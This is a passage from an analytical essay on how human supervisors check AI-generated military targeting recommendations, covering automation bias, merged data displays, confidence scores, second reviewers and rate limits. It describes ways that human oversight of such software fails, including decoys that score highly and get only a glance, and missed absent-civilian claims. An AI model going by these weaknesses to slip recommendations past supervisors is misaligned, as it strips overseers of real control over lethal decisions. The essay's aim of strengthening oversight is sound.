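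To measure how often supervisors catch wrong recommendations, a trainer has to plant some among the real ones in an exercise. A small test gives only a rough estimate. A supervisor who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. Planted errors also have to be rare, or the exercise will keep supervisors more alert than real work does.

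### Does merged data leave more room for judgment?

Advocates of data fusion reasonably reply that without a merged picture, a tired supervisor has to do clerical work and does it badly. That work also takes time. If a supervisor spends 100 seconds of a two-minute check finding the right video, converting directions and comparing coordinates, only 20 seconds are left to think about whether to attack. Software that did those tasks instantly would leave the full two minutes for that decision.

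Porat and colleagues found some support for this in a simpler job. They asked five experienced military drone operators to monitor the health of five simulated aircraft by comparing numbers on a screen with a paper checklist. Checking each aircraft took five minutes, and operators found the work exhausting within an hour. The experimenters then showed all the aircraft at once and marked each number as normal, borderline or faulty. With this display, the check took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults early, after about five seconds on average.

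But although the display quickly alerted operators to a fault, it didn't help them find the cause, which had taken 13 minutes on average with the old display. Something similar could happen with targets. A red box around a van gets the supervisor's attention at once, but understanding why the box is there may take as long as before.

Porat and colleagues also used the time saved to double each operator's fleet from five aircraft to ten, to find out how many one person could supervise. If operators checked the aircraft one after another, a full round of five took 25 minutes with the old display and 10 with the new one. A round of ten took 20 minutes, so the larger fleet used up most of the time saved. An army under pressure would be tempted to do the same. A commander who hears that a check now takes one minute may well ask for 60 an hour, and the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy lists fast "kill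 chains" among its aims.

It is also harder to check for things the software hasn't found than to confirm what it has. A supervisor can confirm a howitzer in a ten-second clip within moments. To confirm that no child is near it, the supervisor has to search the whole scene, which a clip centred on the gun may not show. The observers in Kabul were focused on the car and missed a visible child.

Critics fear that supervisors will approve a picture they can't check. This fear is most justified for claims that something is absent, such as "no civilians" or "no friendly troops". A merged display that didn't mislead supervisors would report these claims differently from detections. It could show that the detector searched 60 per cent of the surrounding area three minutes ago and can't detect people under roofs.

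### Comparing the remedies

Showing uncertainty is easy and helps supervisors decide where to spend their time. In the earlier example, a supervisor who can fully check only 29 of 40 cases could give ten-second glances to the 11 the software is surest of. This works if the software's confidence scores are accurate, but a good decoy will score highly and so get only a glance.

Confidence scores alone may not improve decisions either. In a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that the scores helped people judge when to trust a program but did not make the joint decisions more accurate, probably because the people had no information that the program lacked. A supervisor who can see only the software's output also lacks independent information.

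Links to the source video address that problem directly. Ukraine's Delta already lets users open the picture behind a symbol. But people in a hurry won't click on a link that takes 40 seconds. Designers can require supervisors to watch the video and record their own judgment before the software shows its recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this sort of design in 2021 and found that it reduced over-reliance on AI, though people liked the most effective versions least. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since Holbrook's participants also answered first and then deferred to the AI. It should work better when the supervisor has real evidence for the first answer.

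Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice from an automated aid, or to miss events it didn't flag. Training people about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. The crews looked at the same displays together. A reviewer who works alone, doesn't know the first verdict and has a different source to consult might do much better, but this takes more staff. Giving forty recommendations an hour two separate two-minute checks each takes 160 minutes of work, which requires at least three people, and four or more to keep the queue short.

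Limiting how fast software sends recommendations gives supervisors time to check them, and every other remedy depends on that time. The software could stop sending recommendations once five are waiting, or lower that limit when a supervisor starts approving them faster than they can watch the clips. Slowing the software can also improve results. Porat and colleagues cite work by Cummings and colleagues in which an automated planner that revised its plans too often overloaded operators and made the whole system perform worse.

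Commanders will object that the enemy doesn't observe the limit, and for some weapons they are right. Directive 3000.09 already exempts certain supervised systems from senior review if they defend a base or a crewed vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles, in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The Tornado's crew died in a case that looked like one of these, so even this exception carries risk. A supervisor watching the van on the road has far more choice, because a drone can usually follow it for another two minutes.
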